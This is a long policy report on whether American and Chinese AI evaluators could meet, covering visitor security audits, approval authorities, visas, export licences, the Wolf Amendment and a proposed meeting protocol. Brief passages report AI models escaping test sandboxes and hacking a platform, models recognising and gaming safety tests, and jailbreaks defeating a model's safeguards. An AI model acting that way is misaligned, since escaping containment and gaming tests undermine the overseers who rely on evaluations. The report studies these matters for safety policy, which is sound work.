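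Officials have relaxed the same check twice and restored it twice. This is understandable, because slow checks delay laboratories' work every week, while a spy scandal occurs perhaps once a decade. But the rules are a poor record of what works, since officials often changed them in response to a backlog or a scandal rather than measured results.

### Recent findings

A more recent audit, GAO's *Strengthening Disclosure Requirements and Assessing Training Could Improve Research Security* (2023), examined how NIST manages its research associates, who work with its staff but are not employees. NIST has about 2,500 associates a year, roughly 800 of them foreign nationals. The auditors compared NIST's policies with federal requirements, interviewed 12 employees who sponsored associates, and read the files of all ten foreign applicants whom NIST had rated medium or high risk in fiscal years 2020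 to 2022.

The main gap was in the screening of American associates. NIST asked foreign associates about their employers, other positions, research funding and participation in foreign talent programs. It asked American associates only about their employers and affiliations. An American with a paid post at a Chinese university could therefore attract less scrutiny than a Chinese student with no such tie. NIST officials said they focused on foreign nationals and countries of concern.

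NIST and the Commerce Department trained researchers in security but did not evaluate whether the training worked. Some employees wanted more examples of the risks they might face. NIST agreed to fix both problems. According to GAO, NIST planned to survey staff about the training by June 2024 and to start using the fuller disclosure form for American associates that September.

The audit mostly examined procedures and did not measure how much information NIST had lost. The figure of ten applicants could mean that NIST attracted few risky people or that it recognized few of them. A reviewer using NIST's stricter 2025 risk matrix would probably have counted many more.

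*Containment Breach*, a recent report from the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, charges that the Energy Department has failed to secure its research and that joint work has helped China's military and technological rise. Hecker says it sounds alarmingly like the Cox report. He replies that China has already risen, and that the United States should protect the fields where it leads but concentrate on staying ahead. The department also prefers selective controls to blanket bans, as its testimony to the House showed.

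Senators Lee and Cotton's count of short visits by Chinese nationals measures contact, which creates chances for a leak, but not how many visitors learned something they should not have. Counts of jointly written papers have the same limit. The papers' contents are public, though Chinese coauthors may also have seen unpublished data while working on them.

### Bad rules and broken rules

Some of these failures came from rules that would not have worked even if everyone had followed them, and others came from staff ignoring reasonable rules. A new order can correct a bad rule, but getting people to follow a good one takes time, staff and inspections.

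| Finding | Type of failure | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| In 1986–87, staff could approve a visit before the indices check came back | Design | The department requires a completed check for nationals of countries of risk |
| Staff never requested most of the missing checks | Following the rules | Entering a request in the national database also requests the check |
| Field offices did not know about a list of foreign organizations suspected of weapons work | Design | Counterintelligence officers must consult a list of organizations of concern |
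| Hosts alone judged whether a subject was sensitive | Design | Export-control staff and other reviewers take part |
| Laboratories did not prepare security plans or file reports after visits | Following the rules | Sites must have plans, but closing out a visit does not require an account of what people discussed |
| NIST asked American associates for less information | Design | NIST planned to use the fuller form |

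The department has therefore corrected most of the design failures on paper. The new order is eight months old, so it is too early to say how well staff follow it. GAO's two audits each covered a much longer period.

A two-day meeting of ten evaluators should avoid some of the old problems. Many of the failures came from processing thousands of people, often at short notice, whereas a host with five named guests and two months' warning can make sure every check is complete. The old audits' findings on subject limits are more worrying, because scientists who hosted visitors tended to see their own field as harmless, and an AI evaluator could easily do the same.

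### Why success is hard to measure

A successful leak usually leaves no trace. If a visitor remembers a useful remark and repeats it in Shanghai, no American record will show it. An office with no known leaks may therefore have good security, or it may be failing to detect them. In 1988 several Energy Department officials told GAO that lax checks had found few problems, which gave the department a false sense of security.

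Better security can increase the number of known leaks while reducing the actual number. Suppose that 1,000 visits lead to ten leaks, and the department discovers two. It then improves its precautions and debriefings, and the next 1,000 visits lead to five leaks, of which it discovers three.

Even when a leak comes to light, investigators may not know which control failed. In 1995, the United States learned that China had detailed information on the US W-88 warhead from an informant who approached the CIA in Taiwan. Suspicion fell on Los Alamos, but according to Hecker, nobody has proved in the decades since that spies obtained the information there. The case therefore doesn't establish whether visitor checks failed.

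In the 1990s, Livermore checked a far larger share of its visitors than its two sister laboratories did, which allows a partial comparison. GAO found 13 suspected intelligence contacts who had entered without a check, all of them at the other two laboratories. This suggests that Livermore knew more about its guests, but GAO had no count of losses at any of the laboratories, so the comparison can't show whether Livermore lost less information. The FBI would not discuss espionage cases and the CIA refused to share its records on visitors, so officials with access to both may know more than the public audits reveal.

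Security agencies could count how many checks finish on time, send testers to see whether escorts notice a wandering guest, or have a trained colleague try to get scientists to reveal a harmless planted fact during a rehearsal. If eight of ten scientists revealed it, their briefing would need improvement. These tests don't measure actual leaks, but they show whether a precaution works under known conditions, which is more useful than counting visitors.

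### What the controls cost

The drawbacks are easier to see, though nobody seems to have measured their total effect. In the 1990s, slow checks forced visitors to cancel. Today Berkeley needs about two months' notice to host a Chinese guest, which is a nuisance for a planned workshop and a serious problem if evaluators urgently need to discuss a dangerous model. NIST's attempt in 2026 to limit how long foreign researchers could stay drove some of them away before the agency had published a policy.

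Ending the nuclear exchanges did more harm. Hecker writes that the scientific environment at Los Alamos suffered badly after 1999. The United States also lost one of its few ways to learn about China's weapons program, shortly before that program began two decades of rapid improvement. It lost a direct way to help protect the Chinese military's nuclear material, although some protection methods may have reached the military through China's civilian institutes.

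It is hard to say how much of this the exchanges would have prevented. China might have limited access anyway as relations worsened, and Hecker naturally tends to think well of a program he helped create. But some of the security gains from stopping the exchanges were smaller than they appeared, since China could also learn from Russian weapons scientists, published American research and its own graduates returning from abroad.

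The Cox committee complained that the government had never properly weighed the risks and benefits of scientific exchanges with the weapons laboratories. The Jeremiah panel, which valued such contacts more highly, asked for such an assessment, but the exchanges ended before anyone had published one.

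## Whose approval would an exchange between AI evaluators need?

By early December 2026 the US and Chinese governments had agreed to hold regular talks about AI, but neither appeared to have announced a meeting between the people who test it.

The talks go back to President Trump's visit to Beijing in May. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said there that the two sides would set up a protocol of best practices to keep the most powerful models from non-state bad actors, as Lawder (2026) reported in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) describes an agreement to launch talks, but Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, write that the leaders discussed a dialogue without formalizing it.

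Bessent and Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, met Vice Premier He Lifeng and Li Chenggang, China's trade negotiator, on September 20 at JPMorgan's headquarters in Manhattan. The Americans proposed that each government warn the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. Greer said that export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment were excluded from the talks, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*.

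Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington ended five days later, and both governments then announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. Their separate announcements differ slightly. The White House said the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. But *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, calls the result the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Hours before the announcement, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement, which still seems right if "formal" means a document that both sides signed.

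Model evaluation reached the official agenda on November 10. Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, it was still unclear from public statements who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

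Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, with large disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved, as Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Bessent afterwards stressed a military result, saying the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The two presidents are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

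### A dialogue led by trade officials

Bessent leads for the United States and He Lifeng for China, and the two men deal with each other mainly on trade. Quartz (2026) reported in July that the other participants had not been settled. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), the Chinese account of the New York meeting, treats AI as part of the consultations on economic and trade issues. Neither CAISI nor CnAISDA, its nearest Chinese counterpart, appears to have a public role.

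This arrangement has advantages for the evaluators, because the two teams meet often and have their presidents' attention. But it ties any technical exchange to the tariff negotiations, so a quarrel over tariffs could cancel a meeting about test methods.

It also means that the person making the promises doesn't run the agency that would have to keep them. CAISI, rather than the Treasury, tests AI models, and it belongs to the Commerce Department under Howard Lutnick. After Shenzhen, Bessent played down differences between his department and Lutnick over AI chip restrictions, according to AsiaOne. Bessent can tell Beijing that the United States will exchange testing practices, but he needs Lutnick's cooperation, or an instruction from the president, to send anyone who knows them.

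A third official has set limits on the agenda. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), wrote that dialogue with other countries "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). That limit would probably allow evaluators to compare ways to measure uplift, but it might rule out a joint proposal for when a company must delay a model.

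Companies matter too, since they own much of what American evaluators know. Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that the planned alert system does not involve the private sector. A technical meeting would also leave companies out unless CAISI consulted the developers whose models it tests.

### Who decides and who advises

Even after a presidential agreement to talk, visiting evaluators would still need permission to enter a building. The table shows who would have a say if CAISI hosted the five Chinese evaluators at Gaithersburg on March 1, 2027.

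| Body | Part in the decision | Power to stop the meeting |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's leadership | Decides whether to hold it | Yes |
| NIST's research security team | Votes to concur, concur with provisos or non-concur | Limited: its leader must consult the director before a refusal becomes final |
| Commerce Department security staff | Clear each visitor to enter | Yes, unless the department's Director for Security overrules them |
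| State Department consular officers | Issue visas | Yes, for each guest separately |
| BIS, with other departments | Licenses controlled technology | Only over what the Americans may release |
| FBI and intelligence agencies | Supply information about the visitors | No formal power |
| Treasury Department | Leads the dialogue | No formal power, though NIST would be unlikely to go ahead over its objection |

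The security agencies named in the table's last rows can therefore warn NIST about a guest but cannot forbid the visit. The National Security Council staff, who coordinate policy among departments, would probably want to approve a meeting this visible. The organizers would be foolish not to ask them, even though no NIST rule requires it.

At Berkeley, the counterintelligence officer's opinion is also advisory. If the official who approves visits disagrees, the dispute goes up through the head of the field office and can reach an Under Secretary. This protects both sides from being quietly ignored, but it takes time, so an officer who loses the dispute may still delay the decision past March 1.

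The indices check gives the intelligence community more influence than the word "advice" implies. An agency can keep a Chinese guest out of Berkeley by objecting or by never answering, and if it never answers, it does not have to give a reason.

If the meeting moved to Shanghai, US federal employees would also need clearance from the US embassy for official travel, and the ambassador could refuse the trip. The Chinese evaluators need permission too, because staff of Chinese public institutions generally cannot travel abroad on official business, or receive an official foreign delegation, without approval from higher authorities.

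CAISI would also have to consult the Secretary of State before making a written arrangement with CnAISDA, because US law requires agencies to do so before they conclude an international agreement. The US-China science and technology agreement, which the two governments renewed for five years in December 2024, would be little help. The State Department said it covers only basic research and excludes critical and emerging technologies such as AI.

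### Visas

Each Chinese evaluator coming to Maryland needs a visa, normally a business visa for a two-day technical meeting. A consular officer in China decides whether to issue it. The officer must refuse anyone they have reasonable grounds to believe is coming to spy or to evade export controls.

If the applicant works in a sensitive field, the officer can request a security review, known as Visas Mantis, from Washington. The State Department circulates the case to other agencies, including the FBI, and sends back an opinion. Officers decide which cases to refer partly by consulting a Technology Alert List. The current list isn't public, but a 2002 version included artificial intelligence under robotics. An AI evaluator from a Chinese state institute is likely to be referred.

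Congressional auditors found that these reviews took an average of 67 days for science students and scholars in spring 2003. By November 2004, the average had fallen to about 15 days, after the State Department added staff and improved its computer links with other agencies. Organizers of a March meeting would be wise to plan for the longer wait and have their guests apply in December.

Visa screening has two gaps. Chinese citizens can hold business visas that last ten years, so a delegate who already has one may not see a consular officer before the trip, although border officers can still refuse entry. Short visits also face looser rules than stays by students and long-term researchers. A proclamation that President Trump issued in 2020, and President Biden left in place, suspends entry on student and exchange visas for Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to bodies that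 support China's "military-civil fusion" policy. It does not cover business visas, so the Tsinghua professor could still come for two days.

### Licences

The meeting needs a licence only if the Americans plan to release something that export law controls for a particular guest. Under a 1995 executive order, BIS can refer the licence application to the Departments of State, Defense and Energy, which have 30 days to recommend approval or refusal. A department that misses the deadline is treated as having no objection, whereas a visitor who needs an indices check is kept out until a reply arrives.

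When departments disagree, the case goes to an interagency committee whose chair, a Commerce appointee, makes the decision. A department that loses can appeal to a more senior panel, then to a cabinet-level board, and finally to the president. The panel and the board both decide by majority vote. The intelligence community takes part in the committee without a vote.

The order allows 90 days for all of this before a case must be settled or sent to the president. An application for a meeting on March 1 would therefore have to be filed by December 1, 2026. Some delays do not count toward the limit, such as waiting for the applicant to supply more information. An agenda that needs no licence is a much better choice.

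### The Wolf Amendment

The law leaves officials to weigh the risks of most scientific contact with China, but the Wolf Amendment bars certain agencies from bilateral work with the country unless they first certify to Congress that the work is safe. Frank Wolf, a Virginia Republican who chaired the House subcommittee responsible for NASA's budget, introduced the amendment in 2011, and Congress has renewed it in its yearly spending acts since.

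In its recent form, the amendment bars NASA, OSTP and the National Space Council from using money from the act to "participate, collaborate, or coordinate bilaterally in any way" with China or a Chinese-owned company, unless a later law specifically authorizes it. NASA also may not host official Chinese visitors at its facilities.

An agency can escape the ban by certifying two things about a planned activity, after consulting the FBI:

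- It poses no risk of transferring technology, data or other information with national security or economic security implications to China or a Chinese-owned company.
- It will not involve knowing interactions with officials whom the United States has determined to be directly involved in human rights violations.

The agency must send the certification to the FBI and the House and Senate appropriations committees at least 30 days before the activity. The certification must describe the activity's purpose, agenda, main participants, place and time.

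The agency has to consult the FBI but does not need its consent, so an agency head could certify a meeting the bureau disliked. Few would do so, because the bureau would receive a copy of the certification and a member of Congress could ask whether the bureau had agreed.

NIST's own framework does not let reviewers rate any activity as risk-free, so a NIST reviewer who followed it could not honestly certify "no risk" even for a meeting with British evaluators. The amendment also covers information with "economic security implications", which could include an unpublished way of getting better performance from a model.

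NASA has nevertheless used the exception. In 2023 it certified to Congress that researchers with NASA funding could apply to study lunar samples that China's Chang'e-5 mission had brought back. That was an easy case because the Americans were receiving the valuable material. A two-day conversation is harder to certify because nobody can know beforehand everything people will say.

The law also affected people it did not cover. In 2013 the organizers of an astronomy conference at a NASA center in California turned away Chinese applicants, citing the amendment. Wolf himself objected that the amendment restricted bilateral activities and the conference was multinational. NASA, which had separately tightened its rules on foreign visitors that year, reversed the decision after several American astronomers announced a boycott. Staff who are unsure what a ban covers tend to refuse, since they don't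 get into trouble for keeping someone out.

#### The White House science office and NIST

OSTP is on the list, so Kratsios's staff would need a certification to plan or join a bilateral technical exchange with China. In May 2011, weeks after the first version of the amendment became law, OSTP spent about $3,500 taking part in talks with Chinese officials in Washington. Congressional auditors concluded that it had broken both the amendment and the Antideficiency Act, which forbids agencies to spend money that Congress has not made available. The Justice Department disagreed, holding that Congress could not use a spending law to stop the president from choosing OSTP officials to conduct diplomacy.

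Congress added the certification procedure later that year, but the constitutional disagreement remains. If Kratsios attended the AI dialogue on the president's behalf, government lawyers could argue that he needed no certification. The argument would be weaker for an OSTP employee who helped evaluators compare statistical methods, because that work looks more like scientific cooperation than diplomacy.

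The amendment does not bind NIST. The same spending act funds NIST, but the restriction names only the three bodies, and no equivalent rule appears to name NIST or CAISI. The amendment also does not cover the Treasury or the National Security Council ("NSC" in the text stands for the National Space Council). CAISI could therefore meet the five Chinese evaluators without certifying anything to Congress, if OSTP did not help organize the meeting. Because the wording lasts only as long as each spending act, the organizers should check the version in force on the day of the meeting.

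Inviting a third country would let CAISI avoid the amendment altogether and would remove one of the warning signs in NIST's framework.

### Three models of approval

American rules on contact with China use three kinds of approval: a manager decides after taking advice, an agency certifies that an activity is safe, or a cabinet member waives a ban and notifies Congress.

| | Advice | Certification | Waiver with notice |
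|---|---|---|---|
| Example | NIST; open laboratories such as Berkeley | Wolf Amendment | Bar on the weapons laboratories |
| Who takes responsibility | A laboratory director or agency manager | The agency that certifies | The Secretary of Energy or the NNSA Administrator |
| Main claim | The benefits justify the remaining risk | There is no risk of a sensitive transfer | The visit serves national security |
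| Minimum notice | One business day at NIST; about two months at Berkeley | 30 days, plus time to consult the FBI | 30 days, plus time for the background review |
| Who learns of it outside the executive branch | Usually nobody | The appropriations committees | Congress |
| Likely target of blame after a leak | The manager, especially one who ignored a warning | The agency, whose certification was wrong | The official who signed, who can still argue that the visit was worth it |

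The advisory model is the fastest at NIST and the easiest to adapt to a particular meeting, but it can blur responsibility. If a leak followed a visit that the whole review team had supported, each member could blame the others. A counterintelligence officer also has a career incentive to be cautious, because an officer who clears a visitor shares the blame for a leak but gets little credit for a useful meeting. The manager has an incentive to approve the meeting, because the scientists who want it work nearby and the officer who doubts it may not.

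Certification makes responsibility clear, but it requires an agency to promise that an activity carries no risk, which the agency cannot know. Any later leak would prove the agency wrong, however careful it had been. Agencies would probably certify few activities, and only narrow ones, and officials may stretch "no risk" to mean "little risk". Neither outcome gives Congress an accurate picture of the danger.

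A waiver shows the trade-off more clearly, since the official can admit that a visit carries some risk and explain why it is still in the national interest. It also makes a political leader answerable for the decision. But cabinet members have little time to consider individual scientists, and waivers for the weapons laboratories have been rare, so they are a poor way to approve a working group that meets every few months.

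For evaluators, the best arrangement would borrow from all three. NIST would still make the decision, the security agencies would give their advice in writing, and a named official would sign a statement of the benefits and the remaining risk. NIST could then send the two appropriations committees a short notice 30 days ahead, although no law requires it. The notice would somewhat reduce NIST's flexibility and invite objections, but it would make it harder for members of Congress to complain afterwards that the agency had not informed them, as two of them did during NIST's dispute over foreign researchers.

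### Pending bills

Some members of Congress want stronger approval requirements. The GATE Act would extend the weapons-laboratory bar to all 17 national laboratories. It would also let the FBI, which now only supplies information, stop a visit to Berkeley on its own. The bill would not affect a meeting at NIST.

Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri introduced a broader bill in January 2025. His office said it would prohibit American companies from conducting AI research in China or in cooperation with Chinese companies. Supporters of such a ban see little point in controlling chips while American researchers pass on their skills in person. The bill might mainly affect which evaluators could attend an exchange, because a company's safety staff would have to ask their lawyers whether comparing test methods counted as research.

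The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and bills it has not passed by then lapse. Their sponsors would have to reintroduce them, so neither bill is likely to be law by March 1. A spending act could bring new limits sooner, because Congress has to pass such acts every year and could extend the Wolf Amendment to NIST by adding one name to its list.

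## Which security objections would strict protocols answer?

No US security agency appears to have taken a public position on exchanges between American and Chinese AI evaluators. An official deciding whether to approve such an exchange would have to rely on what agencies, members of Congress, former officials and analysts have said about Chinese AI companies and about talks with China in general.

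### The case against

Opponents can point to recent conduct by Chinese companies. On September 8, 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory on "Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns". Distillation means training an AI model on the answers of a stronger one. The agencies said DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens (words or parts of words) from US models since 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). The companies spread millions of requests across accounts and platforms, CyberScoop reported. The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate research technique, according to Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn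 of China-based AI distillation campaigns*. They object to the companies using it to take restricted, proprietary abilities.

In a joint November report on Chinese AI models, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party found that much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities extracted from American models. Their chairmen wrote that Chinese developers increasingly "answer to Beijing" and compared Chinese AI to Huawei's network equipment, which American carriers kept buying despite warnings from Congress and which later cost billions of dollars to replace. An opponent of evaluator meetings could apply the same lesson to small technical exchanges, which also look harmless at the start.

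Opponents can also cite Article 7 of China's 2017 National Intelligence Law, which requires organizations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work. Even an honest Chinese evaluator therefore cannot credibly promise to keep a conversation from the government.

Opponents also worry about know-how, which passes easily in conversation. One remark, such as "we stopped using that method because it missed things", can save the other side weeks of work. The Commerce Department's rules on deemed exports reflect the same concern, and in 1999 the Cox committee made a similar complaint about scientists' visits.

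The American lead is now short enough for weeks to matter. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found that the best open-weight (publicly downloadable) model in June 2026 trailed the leading closed models by four to seven months in cyber abilities, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. If the lead is five months, advice that saves a Chinese developer one month removes a fifth of it.

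### The case for

Supporters of talks reply that the United States needs to know what China is doing. In July 2026, former senior US officials who had worked on China argued that talks would serve American security even without an agreement (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). One of them, Jeannette Chu, the export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, said that talking is "how we get visibility into where China is going", including its successes and failures. She thought that without contact, Washington would find it harder to understand or exploit China's vulnerabilities.

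This argument should appeal to a security agency, but it works only if Chinese delegates say something informative. It also makes the meeting less attractive to the delegates, because Chu openly described the talks as a way to find weaknesses.

Other supporters stress dangers that both countries face. Representative James Walkinshaw, a Virginia Democrat, said in November that the Chinese Communist Party doesn't want rogue AI agents attacking its water systems any more than Americans do (Robles and DiMolfetta, *Ongoing AI dialogue with China is necessary in coming Congress*, 2026). Before the September summit, a group of his colleagues had called for AI diplomacy (House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats, *Meeks, Bera, Jacobs Lead 26 Democrats in Urging AI Diplomacy with China*, 2026).

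The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* lists several cases in which AI models acted outside the limits of a test. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of their training environment and hacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Moonshot's Kimi K3 later escaped from a test environment too. American and Chinese evaluators therefore need to know how to build a sandbox (a sealed-off computer environment) that can hold a capable model.

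At a Brookings Institution event in October, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, suggested starting with exchanges on evaluating the risk of losing control of AI and on testing models that behave differently once they recognize a test, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). He thinks such exchanges could improve safety without requiring either country to accept binding limits. James Lewis, a former negotiator with China, told the same audience that arms control was the wrong model for now because the two governments see the risks differently and lack the data. He thought standards and guidelines were more realistic.

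The most practical argument for evaluator meetings concerns models that Chinese companies release worldwide. In August, Z.ai announced that it would hold back the weights of its new model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). The delay achieved little. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques got around the released model's safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but their result fits what CAISI had found with the previous version.

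Z.ai had apparently recognized the danger but had no good way to reduce it. With better evaluation, the company might have learned that its safeguards were too weak. However, according to the two House committees, anyone can strip the safeguards from such a model with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. An exchange would therefore help most if it influenced whether and when developers release the weights, as well as how they train models to refuse requests.

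### What CAISI can learn without a meeting

Opponents can reasonably ask why Americans should meet Chinese evaluators at all when CAISI can download Chinese models and test them in private. The president's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to test these models, and CAISI has published results since 2025. The table shows its main findings from 2026.

| Model | What CAISI found | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
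| DeepSeek V4 Pro | About eight months behind the best US models | Covered ability and cost, not safeguards |
| GLM-5.2 | Probably the most capable open-weight model at its release; never refused in ten tasks that involved building cyberattacks | CAISI tested its own copy, not Z.ai's online service |
| Kimi K3 (tested jointly with Britain) | Completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts | The way the model was hosted allowed only some of the tests |
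| GLM-5.3 | The most cyber-capable open-weight model so far | Covered cyber abilities only |

These tests can correct a developer's claims. DeepSeek's own results suggested that V4 Pro matched American models released about two months earlier. CAISI (2026) included private tests that DeepSeek could not have trained on, and found that the model performed more like GPT-5, which was then eight months old.

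CAISI combines many tests into one scale, on which a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a given task. It gave DeepSeek V4 Pro 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 1,260. With a 460-point lead, GPT-5.5 has about 14 times the odds, so it would succeed about 93 percent of the time on a task that DeepSeek's model has an even chance of solving.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) also examined safeguards. The model refused most openly malicious cyber requests, but it helped build attacks when the request did not sound malicious. It answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. CAISI graded those answers for detail, not accuracy, so the published results do not show whether the model would help someone make a weapon.

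Private testing by outsiders can also underestimate a model, because the developer may know unpublished ways to improve its performance. Z.ai supplied a special instruction for mathematics tests, and without it the model's scores were 5 to 10 percent lower. CAISI could use the instruction because Z.ai had published it.

Small samples are another problem. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), one success in ten attempts is consistent with a true success rate from below 1 percent to about 45 percent. The evaluators also had to estimate Kimi K3's overall cyber ability from a single benchmark.

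Chinese models are also getting better at noticing tests, and a model that behaves well only because it has recognized a test will look safer than it is. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported that this ability rose from almost nothing to near the American level within a few months. In one case, DeepSeek's V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was probably fictional.

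Above all, CAISI can test only the models it can obtain. It can't learn from downloaded weights what the developer tested before release, what result would have delayed the release, or what the developer is training now. The House Homeland Security Committee cites reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. If it did, CAISI could lose access to the models it most needs to test.

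Some of the limits are on the American side. Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to the Commerce Secretary in August about reports that officials had blocked CAISI from publishing some assessments. Khanna (2026) also complained that CAISI had stopped publishing results on Chinese censorship and propaganda and had lost two leaders since April. Meeting Chinese evaluators would not solve any of these problems.

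The objection is therefore right about released models. CAISI does not need Chinese help to measure how well GLM-5.3 writes attack code, and a meeting on that subject would add risk for little benefit. But CAISI can't learn from its tests how Chinese institutions evaluate models before release or what they do with a worrying result. A meeting would be worth the trouble only if it were about those practices.

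### Seven objections

The table matches each main objection with a precaution.

| Objection | Main precaution | What it removes | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| China will plant participants | Named delegates, record searches and no late substitutes | Known intelligence officers, if the records identify them | A genuine evaluator with instructions to collect information |
| Guests will elicit secrets | Closed topics, rehearsed refusals, and American delegates who know few current secrets | Most of the valuable information a guest could obtain | Slips, visible reactions and general expertise |
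| Someone will compromise devices | Clean devices; no files or drives accepted | Stored data and saved passwords | Eavesdropping on what people say |
| The exchange will help Chinese AI development | Published methods only | New techniques | Hints about which published techniques work best |
| China will cultivate American experts later | A shared mailbox, no paid invitations, and follow-up interviews | Most private contact through official channels | Friendships, and people who don't report them |
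| Americans will share more than they receive | Written answers to the same questions, exchanged in advance | A meeting at which only one side contributes | Vague or false answers |
| CAISI can test the models alone | A written statement of what only a meeting could reveal | Meetings without a clear purpose | The answers may not justify the risk |

Vetting will not catch every planted participant, so it is safer to assume that every Chinese delegate will report everything to the government. If the Americans say only what they are willing for Beijing to hear, opponents and supporters of the meetings don't need to agree on how Beijing applies its intelligence law. A trained intelligence officer would still be better than an ordinary scientist at reading reactions and spotting Americans worth approaching later.

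The second precaution, similar to bringing a clean device, is to send evaluators who have not worked on an unreleased model for six months. They have much less to give away, because developers will have released most of the models they tested. This protects against leaks better than a briefing does, since it doesn't depend on memory or self-control. But CAISI's best experts probably work on the newest models, which would rule them out. CAISI could fill some places with university or national laboratory scientists who know the methods but not the companies' plans.

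Distillation is a weaker argument against a meeting than it first appears. Two seven-hour days of continuous talk produce about 126,000 words. A billion tokens is roughly 750 million words, about 6,000 times as much, and a company can collect them without meeting anyone, so cancelling the meeting would not stop it. But one sentence from an expert may be worth more than a million routine answers from a model. American evaluators may also know how companies detect suspicious accounts. Protocols should rule out discussing this, even in general terms, because it would help the companies that the three agencies accused.

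In 2024 the Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). That case, the best-known recent prosecution, did not involve a scientific meeting either. An employee with access to a company's systems can take far more than a conference guest can. The danger of a meeting is that it could be the first step towards recruiting such an employee.

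Later cultivation is the hardest objection to answer, because security staff can control a two-day meeting but not the friendships that continue for years afterward. They could send different Americans to each meeting to limit personal ties, but participants would then spend much of their time getting to know one another. A small permanent team would be more productive but also more exposed to cultivation. For a first meeting, a permanent team with regular follow-up interviews seems better, because a counterintelligence officer can keep in touch with five people more easily than with fifty.

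Which side is more open depends partly on what is compared. Chinese companies release the weights of some of their best models, while the leading American companies keep theirs private. However, Z.ai published no results of its own on GLM-5.2's safeguards or cyber abilities. Because the Chinese side has shared little about pre-release testing, American negotiators should ask for written answers on that subject. They could cancel the trip if the answers contained nothing new.

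### A package for a first meeting

The following package is original to this report, and no agency has proposed or approved it. It assumes a two-day meeting in Singapore, whose evaluators have already led joint tests with several other countries. The Singaporeans would join the discussions as well as host them. That would make the meeting multinational, so the White House science office could help plan it without a certification under the Wolf Amendment.

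Five Americans, five Chinese and three Singaporeans, one of whom would chair, would attend. Four of the Americans would be evaluators who had not worked on an unreleased model in the past six months. The fifth would lead the team but give no talks, to be free to interrupt. Neither side would bring employees of AI developers. CAISI would accept no substitutes in the last 30 days before the meeting.

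**Topics.** Each half-day would have one subject:

1. how many times to repeat a test, and how to report the uncertainty
2. why two teams get different scores from the same open model on the same public benchmark
3. how to tell whether a model has recognized a test
4. what published reports of escaped models teach about building sandboxes

For the second subject, both teams would run the benchmark at home before the meeting, using the same instructions. Even published American figures differ enough to discuss. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 about 21 percent on a test of building software attacks, and a few weeks later its joint report with Britain gave the model 24 percent on the same test.

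The closed topics would be unreleased models, private test questions, unpublished capability elicitation methods, unfixed weaknesses in safeguards, companies' plans, and how to detect distillation. The Americans would decline every question on these topics, even those with harmless answers.

Each American would carry a clean laptop and a basic phone, use a temporary mailbox, and accept no drives or files. Phones would stay outside the meeting room.

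| Time | Step |
|---|---|
| 90 days before | CAISI names one accountable official and writes down what it hopes to learn. NIST's leadership, the Treasury and the National Security Council staff agree in principle. CAISI consults the State Department. |
| 75 days before | The delegations exchange names, employers and CVs. US agencies search their records, although no rule requires this for a meeting abroad. |
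| 60 days before | Each side sends short written answers to the same six questions about testing before release. |
| 45 days before | The accountable official decides whether the answers justify a meeting. If so, reviewers settle the agenda and begin clearing slides. |
| 30 days before | Security agencies give written advice. The official signs a statement of the benefits and remaining risks, and CAISI notifies the appropriations committees. |
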